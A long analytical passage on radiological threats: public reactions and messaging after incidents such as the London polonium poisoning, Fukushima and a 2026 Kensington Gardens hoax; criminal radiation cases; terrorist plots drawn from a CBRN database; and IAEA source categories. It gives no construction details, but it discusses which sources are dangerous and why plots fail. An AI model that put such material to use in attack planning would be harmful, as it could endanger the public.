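Hospitals and screening centres could be overcrowded even if nobody panicked. In *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism*, Bodas, Ragoler and colleagues (2021) describe as unsubstantiated health officials' belief that thousands of people would seek hospital treatment after an unconventional attack. The belief may be unsubstantiated as a general rule, but about 112,000 people were screened at Goiânia, of whom only 249 were contaminated.

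In London, far more people felt at risk than were tested for polonium. The city had roughly 6 million adults in 2006, so the survey implies that about 700,000 of them felt at risk. Only a little over 700 UK residents were tested, according to *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2011). Health teams had identified 11 contaminated locations, worked out who had been at risk there and offered those people urine tests. The short list of places probably helped everyone else decide that they did not need a test.

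After a bomb, the contaminated area would be harder to define. Suppose that a tenth of those 700,000 worried people had asked for a body scan, and that each scan took five minutes:

70,000 people ÷ 288 scans per team per day ≈ 243 team-days

Fifty teams working round the clock would need about five days to clear the queue. Contaminated people should wash within hours, so the main danger is that the few who need help would be delayed by thousands who do not.

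### Harm from evacuation and distress at Fukushima

The March 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima, Japan, is the best modern evidence that avoiding radiation can do more harm than the radiation. The United Nations committee that assesses radiation has found no illness among residents that it can attribute directly to their exposure. But officials in Fukushima prefecture have certified more than 2,300 deaths, mostly among older people, as indirect results of the disaster. That is more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. The certified deaths include people who died from interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide, and evacuation did not cause all of them.

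Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied 715 residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city near the plant. After the accident and evacuation, residents died at about 2.7 times the previous rate. The first move was the most dangerous, and the distance travelled made no clear difference. The increase varied widely between homes, and one home had no detectable increase, which suggests that preparation and care matter as much as the decision to move.

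For comparison, if 100 nursing home residents each received 20 mSv, the linear model would predict:

100 people × 0.02 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 0.1 deaths

Even that is too high for people in their eighties, who have few years left for a cancer to develop. The evacuation as a whole may still have been right, because officials did not know how much worse the reactors would get, and younger people had more to gain by leaving. But for frail patients, staying indoors with enough staff and supplies would often have been safer than a hurried bus journey.

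In a prefectural survey of evacuees in early 2012, about 15% of adults had symptoms of serious psychological distress, compared with about 3% of Japanese adults in normal times. Many of the evacuees had lost their homes, jobs or relatives, so the survey cannot show how much of the distress was due to fear of radiation.

People who had lost much less were worried too. In December 2011, nine months after the Fukushima accident, 299 Britons who had contacted their government about it answered a questionnaire. Most had been in or around Tokyo, well outside the evacuation zone. When they thought about the leak, 30% were still highly anxious and 16% were distressed. About a third had left Japan, and 62 people gave the radiation as a reason. Their leaving was hardly panic either, since the British government had advised its citizens to consider it.

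People who felt very uncertain about the radiation had 23 times the odds of high anxiety of those who felt no uncertainty, though the margin of error runs from 8 to 66. The link may work in both directions, because anxious people also find it harder to feel sure. Respondents rated the British government as more credible than the Japanese government or either country's media. But among those who distrusted the British government, people who had listened to its chief scientist's telephone briefings were more likely to be distressed. The briefings may have upset them, or distressed people may have been more likely to dial in.

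### The Kensington Gardens claim

A group can cause some disruption just by claiming to have used radioactive material. In April 2026 an online video showed two men in protective suits launching drones, and a group calling itself Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamia claimed to have attacked the Israeli embassy in London. The group said the drones carried "radioactive and dangerous carcinogenic chemicals", according to Jewish News' *Police confirm investigation after video claims Israeli embassy targeted by drones*.

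On Friday 17 April, police closed Kensington Gardens, a royal park near the Israeli embassy, to examine some discarded items, including two jars of powder. Some officers wore protective clothing as a precaution. In *Statement on ongoing incident in Kensington Gardens*, the Metropolitan Police said that the embassy had not been attacked and that they did not believe the risk to the public had increased. They announced in *Kensington Gardens reopened following police search* that they had found nothing harmful or hazardous in the items. The park reopened on Saturday, according to The JC's *London park near Israeli embassy reopens*.

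Police said only that they were investigating whether the jars were connected with the video. They arrested one man in Ealing, west London, on 21 April, who was released without charge, and another in Devon on 26 April, who was released on bail until July, according to *CTP London investigation into Kensington Gardens incident continues*.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, nevertheless called the events in London a "radiological incident" in *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical*, and used them to argue that Europe needs more radiation detectors. That may be true, but the events are poor evidence for it, because police reported no radioactive material and no attack. If anything, detectors are useful in a case like this because they let officials reopen a park quickly.

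Police had found unidentified powder close to the embassy, so they could hardly have ignored the video. A group that wants to close a public place therefore needs only a plausible threat, and AI tools can make a false video easier to produce. But the disruption ended as soon as police had tested the items, whereas real caesium in the grass would have kept the park closed for much longer.

### Which messages help

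*What does Germany think about radiation?* (2024), a telephone survey of 2,002 people for the BfS, Germany's radiation protection office, found that only a minority knew how to act in a radiation emergency, but willingness to follow government instructions was high. More than half were worried about a nuclear accident or weapon in wartime.

In London in 2006, the health authorities' most successful message was that anyone who had not been in a known contaminated area was not at risk. According to King's College London, 71% of those surveyed recognised it as correct, compared with 15% to 58% for the other messages. People could use it to work out whether they were in danger without having to understand polonium. Those who had been in contaminated places needed more information, and many wanted a better explanation of their own test results.

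*Communicating with the Public Following Radiological Terrorism* (2012), by Pearce, Rubin and colleagues, used focus groups and national telephone surveys in Britain and Germany to study reactions to a hidden radiation source. People who misunderstood how the source could harm them, or how likely they were to have been exposed, worried more and were more likely to plan actions that would hamper the health response. In later focus groups, videos and leaflets corrected both misunderstandings. Pearce and colleagues recommended explaining how the radiation reaches people and how far the danger extends.

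*The Impact of Communication Materials on Public Responses* (Rogers, Amlôt and Rubin, 2013) tested a leaflet for people to read after a dirty bomb attack. The researchers showed focus groups mock news reports of an explosion, then of official advice to stop sheltering, and finally of people being told to return to a cleaned district while an independent scientist disputed the advice. In 2007, 22 people saw the reports without the leaflet. In 2008, another 16 saw them without it, and 48 received it after the first report of the explosion. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 0 (not likely, or not credible) to 100.

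| Question | No leaflet, 2007 | No leaflet, 2008 | Leaflet, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you go indoors and stay there? | 86 | 80 | 74 |
| Would you stop sheltering when told it was safe? | 47 | 44 | 68 |
| Would you return home after the cleanup? | 17 | 39 | 54 |
| How credible was the official advice? | 33 | 39 | 66 |
| How credible was the independent scientist? | 73 | 61 | 52 |

People without the leaflet believed the scientist more than the authorities, while those with it believed the authorities more. One participant had imagined mushroom clouds but now thought a dirty bomb would "just take out a street". The only statistically significant differences were in leaving shelter and in how credible people found official advice.

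The result for returning home is weaker than it looks, because the two groups without a leaflet were already 22 points apart. People gave their answers about going indoors before anyone had received the leaflet, so the lower score in the last column must reflect differences between the groups. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and some participants may have wanted to please them.

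The leaflet also gave reasons for the advice. One participant without the leaflet could not see how undressing and washing would help someone who had already breathed in the smoke. Washing helps only with dust on the outside of the body. Carter, Drury and colleagues warn in *Public communication needs during incidents involving emergency decontamination* that poor communication could make people more anxious and less willing to go through decontamination. Too much reassurance can also do harm. Another participant thought the leaflet might make some people complacent about getting treatment.

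Gauntlett and colleagues found only two controlled experiments that tested messages to the public. In one, a clearer leaflet about nuclear safety helped people remember some of the advice but did not significantly change whether they intended to follow it. In the other, materials for people who read poorly made them more willing to shelter. Both studies measured what people said they would do, so no trial has yet shown that a message reduces harmful behaviour in a real radiation emergency.

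Parents' desire to reach their children may be the hardest problem for any message about sheltering. In surveys about dirty bombs, between 11% and 15.5% of people said they were unlikely to stay indoors as instructed, often because they wanted to fetch or check on their family. In one survey, 55% of parents said they would try to collect their children from school even if they knew where the children were and what the school planned to do. People said they would be more willing to shelter if they could talk to their relatives or knew those relatives were safe. A call or text from the school might therefore keep more parents indoors than a leaflet about radiation.

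## Hidden radiation sources and radioactive poisoning

Criminals have used radiation against particular people by irradiating them with a hidden source (a radiological exposure device) or by poisoning them with radioactive material. Either can give a few people much higher doses than most people would get from a dirty bomb. Officials cannot tell people to shelter or wash if nobody knows there is radiation.

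| | Hidden source | Radioactive poison | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the radiation comes from | Outside the body | Material inside the body | Both |
| Who gets the highest dose | People who spend a long time nearby | The person who takes it in | Probably people close to the explosion |
| Likely first sign | Unexplained illness or reddened skin | Unexplained illness | The explosion |
| What remains afterwards | Nothing, once someone removes an intact capsule | Traces in places where people have carried the material | Contaminated streets and buildings |

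Doctors are often slow to recognise radiation sickness, as they were at Goiânia, because vomiting and tiredness have much more common causes. Nénot (2009), in *Radiation accidents over the last 60 years*, says the real number of radiation accidents is unknown because people often fail to recognise them at first. Similarly, criminal poisoning is among the least frequently detected crimes, partly because the symptoms look like ordinary disease and the police do not suspect a crime, according to Brunka, Ryl and colleagues (2022), in *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020*.

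### Three weeks without a diagnosis

Alexander Litvinenko was an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service, until it dismissed him in 1998 for publicly accusing it of illegal activity. He moved to London in 2000, became a prominent critic of President Vladimir Putin, and took British citizenship in October 2006. He fell ill on the night of 1 November and died on 23 November. The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016) describes those three weeks in detail.

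The first ambulance crew thought he had a stomach bug or flu and advised him to stay at home. A second crew took him to hospital on 3 November, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis. His blood counts then dropped and his hair began to fall out. Around 9 November his wife asked whether someone could have poisoned him, and a doctor told her it was unlikely.

A blood specialist who took over his care on 13 November thought he looked like a leukaemia patient after chemotherapy and whole-body irradiation. Two days later, staff checked him with a Geiger counter and found nothing, because the polonium-210 that was killing him emits almost only alpha particles, which cannot pass through the skin.

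On 16 November, early test results pointed to thallium, a poisonous metal. Doctors gave him Prussian blue, the drug that had helped patients in Goiânia, and he felt better for a while. But his thallium level was too low to explain his severe illness, and he had none of the nerve damage that thallium usually causes. By 21 November, the poisons specialists no longer thought thallium was the cause and suggested looking for radioactive material.

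That day a toxicologist said on television that the poison might be radioactive thallium. A detective saw the interview and suggested a test, so the police sent samples to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Its scientists found polonium overnight, but at a meeting the next day the experts thought the reading came from the plastic sample bottle. Tests on a second, larger sample confirmed the polonium on the afternoon of 23 November, a few hours before Litvinenko died.

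An earlier diagnosis might not have saved Litvinenko, but it would have let officials find and close contaminated rooms sooner. Staff and customers had been using some of them for three weeks.

### Whom the inquiry held responsible

Sir Robert Owen, the judge who chaired the inquiry, used the word "sure" for findings that met the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. For other findings he used the civil standard, under which a fact only has to be more likely than not.

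Owen was sure that two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, had poisoned Litvinenko at a London hotel, that they meant to kill him, and that they had already tried once in October. He was also sure that they were acting for someone else, and he found a strong probability that the FSB was directing Lugovoy. He concluded that the FSB's head, Nikolai Patrushev, and President Putin had probably approved the operation.

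The case against the Russian state was circumstantial. It rested on motive, the deaths of other critics of Putin, and Putin's later support for Lugovoy. Owen also considered the polonium a strong indicator that some state was involved, since ordinary criminals would probably have chosen a simpler method and reactors that can make polonium are generally under state control. The scientific evidence did not establish that the polonium came from Russia.

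Owen also relied on secret government evidence that the public cannot check, although he considered the circumstantial case strong without it. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the inquiry "politicised" (BBC, 2016), and Lugovoy called the finding against him "absurd" (DW, *Putin 'probably approved' spy's murder*, 2016). In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the killing.

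No criminal court has tested the evidence. The inquiry had no power to convict anyone, Russia does not extradite its citizens, and both men declined to give oral evidence. Kovtun died in 2022.

### How far the polonium spread

The poisoners targeted only Litvinenko, but they and he left traces of polonium across London. More than 200 police officers worked on the case immediately after his death, and investigators examined over 60 places, including offices, restaurants, aircraft and a football stadium. Officials considered 50 places in London contaminated, according to Gill's *Decontamination of polonium traces from Litvinenko case presented a mammoth task*. Only 11 were contaminated enough to pose a health risk to people who had been there.

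Health officials tested urine samples from 753 people. The table uses figures from *Polonium-210* (2010) by the Health Protection Agency, which was responsible for public health in such emergencies. The agency estimated doses only for people whose results were above a set reporting level.

| Estimated dose from the polonium | People |
|---|---|
| Below the reporting level | 614 |
| Less than 1 mSv | 86 |
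| 1 to 6 mSv | 36 |
| 6 mSv or more, up to about 100 mSv | 17 |

For an upper estimate of the harm to the whole group under the linear model, suppose that each of the 139 people above the reporting level received the highest dose in their row:

(86 × 1) + (36 × 6) + (17 × 100) ≈ 2,000 mSv, or 2 sieverts

2 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 0.1 deaths

The polonium will therefore probably not kill any of them, and *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* concluded that none had taken in enough to make harm to their health likely. Those affected included hotel and restaurant workers, customers of the hotel bar, and visitors to the family's home. Hospital staff had looked after Litvinenko for nearly three weeks without knowing that he was contaminated. Nurses were more likely to be contaminated than other staff who cared directly for patients.

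Many visitors had left Britain by the time anyone knew about the polonium. British Airways contacted 33,000 passengers who had flown on contaminated aircraft, according to edie, an environmental news site. The Health Protection Agency worked with 48 other countries to trace people who might have visited contaminated places in London. In the United States, health officials set out to contact about 160 people in 20 states, according to the CDC's *Information about public health issues related to Polonium-210 contamination*. About 17 chose to be tested, and none had a worrying result.

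### Cleaning up and paying for it

Most of the contaminated places were in Westminster, in central London. Westminster City Council's *Framework strategy for dealing with radioactive contamination* (2007) describes the contamination as extremely patchy, with small spots on otherwise clean surfaces. Alpha emitters do little harm outside the body, so a coat of paint might be enough where the polonium was firmly stuck to a hard surface.

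Polonium-210 also has a half-life of only 138 days, so about a thousandth of it remains after four years. More than 90% of caesium-137 would remain after that time, and its gamma rays would pass through the paint. These differences are a large part of why London was easier to deal with than a city contaminated by a caesium bomb would be.

Even so, the cleanup took months. Cleaners dealt with several lightly contaminated places immediately, which left nine badly contaminated sites in Westminster. The last of these reopened in July 2007, according to a UK government case study. Litvinenko's home took longer because officials had trouble reaching the landlord. There were too few monitoring teams and specialist contractors. No agency was responsible for finding somewhere to put the waste, so the council had to hire a consultant and negotiate disposal itself.

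The police spent nearly £1 million and the Health Protection Agency another £2 million, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Westminster's staff costs were about £250,000. The total was roughly £3.25 million, or a little over $6 million at the time, compared with $156 million for the caesium accident in Seattle. The London figure is lower partly because it leaves out cleaning and lost business. Owners and occupiers paid for the specialist surveys and cleaning themselves.

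### Other criminal cases

In 2002 Gu Jiming, a nuclear scientist in Guangzhou, China, irradiated a business rival with iridium-192, as Johnston recounts in *Guangzhou radiological assault, 2002*. The victim had headaches, vomiting, memory loss and bleeding gums for weeks before a medical examination in July. More than 70 other people at the hospital where the victim worked reported symptoms. A court gave Gu a suspended death sentence.

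Thirty years earlier, a father in Texas who used radioactive sources in his oil industry work had deliberately irradiated his young son. The boy survived with severe injuries and needed repeated surgery, and a court convicted the father. In 1995 someone contaminated a pregnant scientist at the US National Institutes of Health with radioactive phosphorus, and 26 of her colleagues also took some in. Investigators never established who did it.

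Glendon Crawford, an industrial mechanic and self-professed member of the Ku Klux Klan, wanted to kill Muslims and others with a modified industrial X-ray machine. In 2015 he became the first person convicted under a 2004 US law against dirty bombs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims*. His accomplice, Eric Feight, pleaded guilty to supporting terrorists and was sentenced to just over eight years.

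The law's name is misleading in Crawford's case. An X-ray machine contains no radioactive material and gives off radiation only while switched on, so his device could not have contaminated anything. It would have been closer to a hidden source than to a dirty bomb, so counting his conviction under this law as an attempt to build a dirty bomb would be a mistake.

Crawford never had a working weapon. He had asked Jewish organisations and the Klan for money, and people he approached alerted the authorities. Undercover FBI agents eventually gave him a device that they had already made safe. The case is good evidence that he intended to kill people, but much weaker evidence that he could have done so, because nobody knows whether he would have found a real supplier.

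### Who succeeds

Most of the people who harmed someone with radiation had a state behind them or worked with radioactive material. The Texas father had lawful access to his sources. Gu is a partial exception, since he was an expert but had no right to the source he used. Nobody knows whether the person responsible at the National Institutes of Health fits the pattern, although a colleague is an obvious possibility. Crawford had no state backing and didn't work with radioactive material, and he failed to harm anyone.

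Access seems to have mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. Owen did not believe that Lugovoy and Kovtun knew exactly what they were handling, which may help explain why they contaminated so many places. They did not need to be experts if someone else had supplied the polonium. Crawford had technical skills from his job, but he had to ask strangers for help, and that gave him away.

All the successful attackers seem to have wanted to hurt one particular person, but in London, Guangzhou and the American laboratory they also exposed dozens of others. Crawford, who wanted to kill many people, ended up with only a disabled device. These cases are too few to show that a larger attack would fail, but none of them was a larger attack that succeeded.

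The known cases are also an incomplete sample. The United Nations committee that reviews radiation accidents excludes malicious acts from its count, according to the UN Information Service. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, a review of the medical literature, found only one deliberate case, Litvinenko's, and missed the Guangzhou case. No record would include a poisoning that doctors mistook for an ordinary illness, or an outsider who gave up before asking anyone for help. The known cases therefore show what kinds of people have succeeded, but not how often people try.

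## What terrorists and insurgents have tried

Crawford is one of several dozen people and groups with political or religious motives who have looked into using radiation as a weapon. Very few of them released anything, and the fullest public record lists no deaths caused by those who did.

Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compile a database called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used the database in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to set a benchmark for a test of AI assistance. They count 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release material. Three led to actual use, and the worst caused 50 casualties.

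| Type of weapon | Plots with apparent intent to release | Plots that led to use | Plots with 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

A radiological plot was about an eighth as likely as a chemical one to end with the weapon being used. This comparison makes the chemical plotters look more capable than they were, because many of their attacks were crude. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) describes one in which two men on motorcycles sprayed acid at schoolgirls in Kandahar, Afghanistan.

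There are also very few radiological cases. If future plots resembled these 42, the true share that end in a release could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 20%. The three completed releases are even weaker evidence of how harmful such an attack would be. If half of all radiological attacks caused 100 or more casualties, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of the first three did. The record is therefore good evidence that plots rarely succeed, but the case that a successful one would kill few people rests on the dose calculations and the accidents.

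### How the database counts

The POICN database covers ideologically motivated events from 1990 onwards. It leaves out events with criminal or personal motives, such as Gu Jiming's irradiation of a business rival. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) defines a "plot" as anything from a group's discussion of whether to seek a weapon to a failed attempt to get one. The researchers also record "proto-plots", where they have no evidence of a plan but do have evidence of something that might lead to one, such as a weapons manual in a suspect's home.

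Gupta and colleagues excluded proto-plots from their 42 cases, along with cases where someone had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten people with it. The second exclusion may rule out the best-known radiological case, the caesium package in Moscow.

The START researchers grade how much they trust the evidence for each event. An event gets the lowest grade if it has only one source, or several that repeat the same original report. The highest grade requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases. Just over half of the events had the highest grade in 2016. The researchers also seem willing to remove cases. The database had 534 events for 1990 to 2015, but Binder and Ackerman's *Pick Your POICN* (2019) reported only 517 for a period two years longer.

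An updated version on START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* has since replaced POICN. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that it held 593 events, of which 9.6%, or about 57, involved radiological material. A version that stopped at 2020 also had 57, so the researchers apparently found few if any new radiological cases in the following four years. Binder puts radiological attacks and attempts at 1.7% of all events, or about ten, and dates the last to 2009. That count is higher than the three uses that Gupta and colleagues count, probably because it includes failed attempts.

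All of this comes from public sources, mostly news reports and court records. Countries with secretive courts or a controlled press are likely to be under-represented, and nobody can count plots that were abandoned in secret. Including these missing plots would make the success rate lower than 7%, since an exploded dirty bomb is much harder to overlook than an abandoned idea, though a hidden radioactive source could more easily escape notice. Governments also sometimes exaggerate the plots they stop, which has the opposite effect on the estimate.

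Other counts are similar. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents in the Journal of Peace Research, cites estimates of 40 cases in which non-state groups pursued radiological material. It also cites more than 60 serious attacks or plots against nuclear facilities, which are a different problem from dirty bombs.

### The caesium package in Moscow

In 1995, during the Chechen separatists' war with Russia, one of their commanders, Shamil Basayev, threatened to detonate radioactive containers in Russian cities. That November he told a Russian television crew where to find one, and the authorities dug up a small explosive package containing caesium-137 from just below the surface of a Moscow park. According to the National Academies committee, Basayev said he wanted to show that his fighters could carry out such an attack, and he described revealing the location as a "small disarmament" signal.

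Basayev's group had brought radioactive material into Moscow and could presumably have released it. The evidence that he intended to is weak, since he ended the plot himself. Concern for civilians is unlikely to have been his reason, because five months earlier he had led a raid on the Russian town of Budyonnovsk in which his men took more than a thousand hostages and over 100 people died. He may have calculated that a package shown on television would frighten Muscovites without provoking the retaliation that a contaminated park would have brought.

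In December 1998 Chechnya's own security service announced that it had found a container of radioactive material attached to a mine near a railway line outside Grozny. It suspected the same group. The service was involved in a struggle between rival Chechen factions at the time, so its account deserves some caution.

### Al-Qaeda, Padilla and Barot

Al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon. It carried out explosive tests in Afghanistan without nuclear material, tried to steal some, and tried to recruit scientists, according to the National Academies committee. It lost the bases where it did this work in the American-led invasion of late 2001. In January 2003 British officials said that documents from Herat, Afghanistan, had convinced them that al-Qaeda had built a small dirty bomb, but nobody has ever presented the device.

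Breiger and colleagues looked for groups of similar cases among 175 well-documented events from 1998 to 2011. One group consisted mainly of attempts to get radiological or nuclear material between 2002 and 2006. Many took place in Europe and had some connection to al-Qaeda. This group may exist partly because police and journalists were looking harder for such cases after the attacks of September 2001.

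The most famous case of those years is also one of the weakest. FBI agents arrested José Padilla, an American citizen, at a Chicago airport on 8 May 2002, after a captured al-Qaeda associate told interrogators about him. When the US attorney general announced the arrest, he warned of "mass death and injury". Padilla had no radioactive material or explosives. Within days of the announcement, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said he did not think there had been a plot beyond "some fairly loose talk".

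A summary that the US government released in 2004 made the idea look even less serious. Padilla and an accomplice had offered al-Qaeda a plan for a nuclear bomb that they had found on the internet. Senior members doubted that it would work, and one of them steered the pair towards blowing up apartment buildings instead. According to a 2014 Senate report, a CIA officer later wrote that Padilla had admitted proposing something spectacular in the hope that al-Qaeda would pay for him to leave Afghanistan. Much of this comes from interrogations of prisoners in secret custody, so the details are uncertain. In 2007 a jury convicted Padilla of conspiring to murder people abroad and of supporting terrorism, but prosecutors never charged him over a dirty bomb.

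The evidence against Dhiren Barot, a British convert to Islam, was much stronger. Police arrested him in August 2004, and two years later he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder. He had written detailed proposals for al-Qaeda's leaders, including attacks on financial buildings in the United States, vehicle bombs in underground car parks in Britain, and a dirty bomb.

Barot clearly intended to kill, but prosecutors accepted that he had no funding, vehicles or bomb-making materials when police arrested him. Experts thought his radiological device would probably not have killed anyone, although he had designed it to affect about 500 people. His main project, the vehicle bombs, was far more dangerous.

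### Unused sources in Mosul

Islamic State, the jihadist group that took over much of Iraq and Syria, captured Mosul, a city with hospitals, laboratories and a large university, in June 2014. In July Iraq reported that the group had seized uranium compounds from the university. The report caused some alarm, but unenriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and makes a poor dirty bomb.

The real danger was the cobalt-60 in old radiotherapy machines, kept in a storage room elsewhere in the city. Western intelligence agencies and a few outside experts knew about the machines but kept quiet for almost three years because they feared alerting the group. When Iraqi forces retook the area in early 2017, they found the machines where the owners had left them, with the cobalt still inside.

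There is no evidence that Islamic State ever tried to use the cobalt. Officials and experts could only guess why it did not. The group may not have known what the machines contained, or it may have feared the radiation.

Binder attributes the last big surge in CBRN attacks, between 2014 and 2017, to Islamic State, and these attacks were chemical. The group was making and firing chemical weapons elsewhere in Iraq and Syria for most of the time that the cobalt sat in storage, so a general reluctance to use unconventional weapons cannot explain why it left the cobalt unused.

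### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* was last updated on 31 December 2024, so more recent cases have to come from courts and the press. Those cases involve illegal sales and propaganda, and none is a documented attempt to build a dirty bomb.

In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom US prosecutors describe as a leader in Japanese organised crime, pleaded guilty to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar. Prosecutors said the material came from the leader of an insurgent group there, who wanted to sell it to pay for conventional weapons. The supposed buyer was an Iranian general, but the man arranging the deal was an undercover American agent.

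In October 2026 a man from Hadley, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to importing plutonium from Russia and selling it, along with other toxic materials, to customers in the United States and abroad. He also admitted possessing explosive materials illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026). The case is worrying because a private seller with a criminal record found buyers for a radioactive substance. But he did not admit to planning an attack, and knowing that the material was plutonium is not enough to tell how much harm it could have done.

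The closest thing to a terrorist case is the US indictment of Al-Saadi, a dual Iraqi-Iranian national. Prosecutors cited footage from the claimed radioactive attack on the Israeli embassy in London, a claim that led police to search Kensington Gardens, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges dual Iraq-Iran national accused of attempting 20 terrorist attacks*. The footage is evidence that someone saw propaganda value in radiation, but it doesn't show that anyone used it.

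Sellers of radioactive material have sometimes sought out terrorists. In 2015 a smuggler in Moldova offered caesium and wanted a buyer from Islamic State, according to an Associated Press investigation summarised in Worthy News' *Nuclear smugglers sought Middle East terrorists*. The man who came to meet him was an informant. Cases like this show that some criminals would sell to a terrorist group, but they are poor evidence that terrorist groups are trying to buy, because the buyers were working with the police.

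### Why there have been so few attacks

Researchers usually give five reasons why there have been few radiological attacks: plotters cannot get a strong source, they lack the skill to use one, they fear the radiation, the police catch them, and they prefer guns and explosives. The four main cases support some of these reasons more than others.

| Case | Had a radioactive source? | Why it went no further | Other violence, planned or carried out |
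|---|---|---|---|
| Basayev, 1995 | Yes | He revealed it himself | Armed raids and hostage-taking |
| Padilla, 2002 | No | Arrest | Bombing apartment buildings |
| Barot, 2004 | No | Arrest | Vehicle bombs |
| Islamic State in Mosul, 2014–2017 | Yes | No known attempt to use it | Guns, bombs and chemical weapons |

The two individuals had no radioactive source when police arrested them. The two armed groups had one, faced no police who could stop them, and still did not use it. Lack of access is therefore a good explanation for why small plots such as Crawford's failed, but it cannot explain why the groups that already had the material did not use it. The FBI had watched Crawford since April 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

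Police work clearly matters, and Binder found that the number of foiled and abandoned CBRN plots seemed to rise and fall with enforcement. But it is hard to judge how much it matters from arrests like these. Padilla and Barot were so far from a working device that they might well have failed on their own, though a plot that the police stop early will always look amateurish because the plotters never get the chance to improve. Searching for a radioactive source also exposes plotters to informants, so lack of access and police work reinforce each other.

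Lack of skill is harder to assess because none of the arrested men got far enough to need much skill. Padilla believed something he had read online, which suggests that he understood very little. Islamic State, however, had enough technical ability to make chemical weapons, and it controlled a university. Only 19 of the 541 people in START's separate database of individual attackers and plotters pursued radiological material, too few to show what training a successful attacker would need.

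Fear of exposure is a plausible explanation, since the scrap collectors in Goiânia and the woodcutters in Georgia fell ill so quickly. It might deter even people who are willing to die, if they expected to become too sick to finish the attack. But for Mosul it is only a guess by outsiders, and in the other three cases nobody has produced a document or confession showing that a plotter gave up for this reason.

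The evidence that terrorists and insurgents prefer conventional weapons is stronger. Al-Qaeda's leaders steered Padilla towards ordinary explosives, and Barot put most of his effort into vehicle bombs. The insurgent leader in Myanmar allegedly wanted to trade nuclear material for guns. In late 2015 Belgian police discovered that an Islamic State cell had been secretly filming a senior nuclear researcher, for reasons that never became clear. In March 2016 members of the same network used ordinary explosives to kill more than 30 people at Brussels airport and on a metro train.

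Binder's figures are consistent with this. Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. Most CBRN plots are chemical, so this is only indirect evidence about radiological ones. The figures also mean that stopping a radiological plot may not stop the plotters from killing people by other means.

Groups prefer explosives partly because of the other obstacles to using radioactive material. Someone who could get a strong source as easily as a gun might choose differently. But Basayev and Islamic State already had access to such material, and they still fought with weapons that kill at once and whose effects they understood. The cases suggest that small groups fail mainly because they lack access, and that larger ones hardly try mainly because they prefer other weapons. That preference is less dependable than the lack of access, because a group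 that cared more about disruption than deaths would have less reason to prefer a gun.

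## How dangerous sources are tracked, guarded and recovered

Small groups that wanted to use radiation as a weapon have failed mainly because they could not get a strong source. The hospitals and companies that own such sources, and the regulators who license them, are mostly responsible for keeping them out of reach. They have to control each source from its sale to its disposal, often decades later. Sources are stolen most often while being transported by road, and several of the worst accidents began with a machine that its owner no longer used.

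### How the five categories work

The IAEA's five categories rank sources by how badly they could injure someone nearby. For each isotope, the agency's experts set a threshold, which is the activity at which a source that nobody controls could cause severe tissue injury. They then compare each source with the threshold:

danger ratio = activity of the source ÷ threshold for its isotope

Category 3 starts at a ratio of 1, category 2 at 10 and category 1 at 1,000. The table follows the descriptions in the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*.

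| Category | What an unshielded source could do | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injure someone permanently within minutes; probably kill a person who stays close for up to an hour | Radiotherapy machines, large irradiators |
| 2 | Injure someone permanently within minutes or hours; possibly kill within hours or days | Industrial radiography, some internal radiotherapy |
| 3 | Injure someone permanently after some hours; death is unlikely | Fixed industrial gauges, surveys of boreholes |
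| 4 | Possibly cause a temporary injury after many weeks, though this is unlikely | Portable gauges |
| 5 | No permanent injury | Some laboratory instruments |

The ratio falls as a source decays, so a source can drop into a lower category. A caesium-137 source with a starting ratio of 2,000 leaves category 1 after 30 years but takes another 200 years to leave category 2. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of just over five years, so a cobalt source with the same starting ratio leaves category 2 after about 40 years.

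The categories rank sources by the tissue injury they can cause, so they are a poorer guide to the street closures and lost business that would follow a dirty bomb. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003) includes the text of the Code of Conduct that experts drafted and sent to the agency's board. In it, they acknowledged this limitation and advised countries to pay attention to any other source whose malicious use might have unacceptable consequences.

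### A voluntary code and binding laws

The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the IAEA's board approved in September 2003, covers sources in categories 1 to 3, except military ones. Under the Code, every country should have an independent regulator that licenses the owners of sources and inspects them, sometimes without warning. Each country should also keep a national register of at least its category 1 and 2 sources. Before exporting one of these, it should notify the importing country and check that the buyer has a licence and that the importing country can regulate the source properly.

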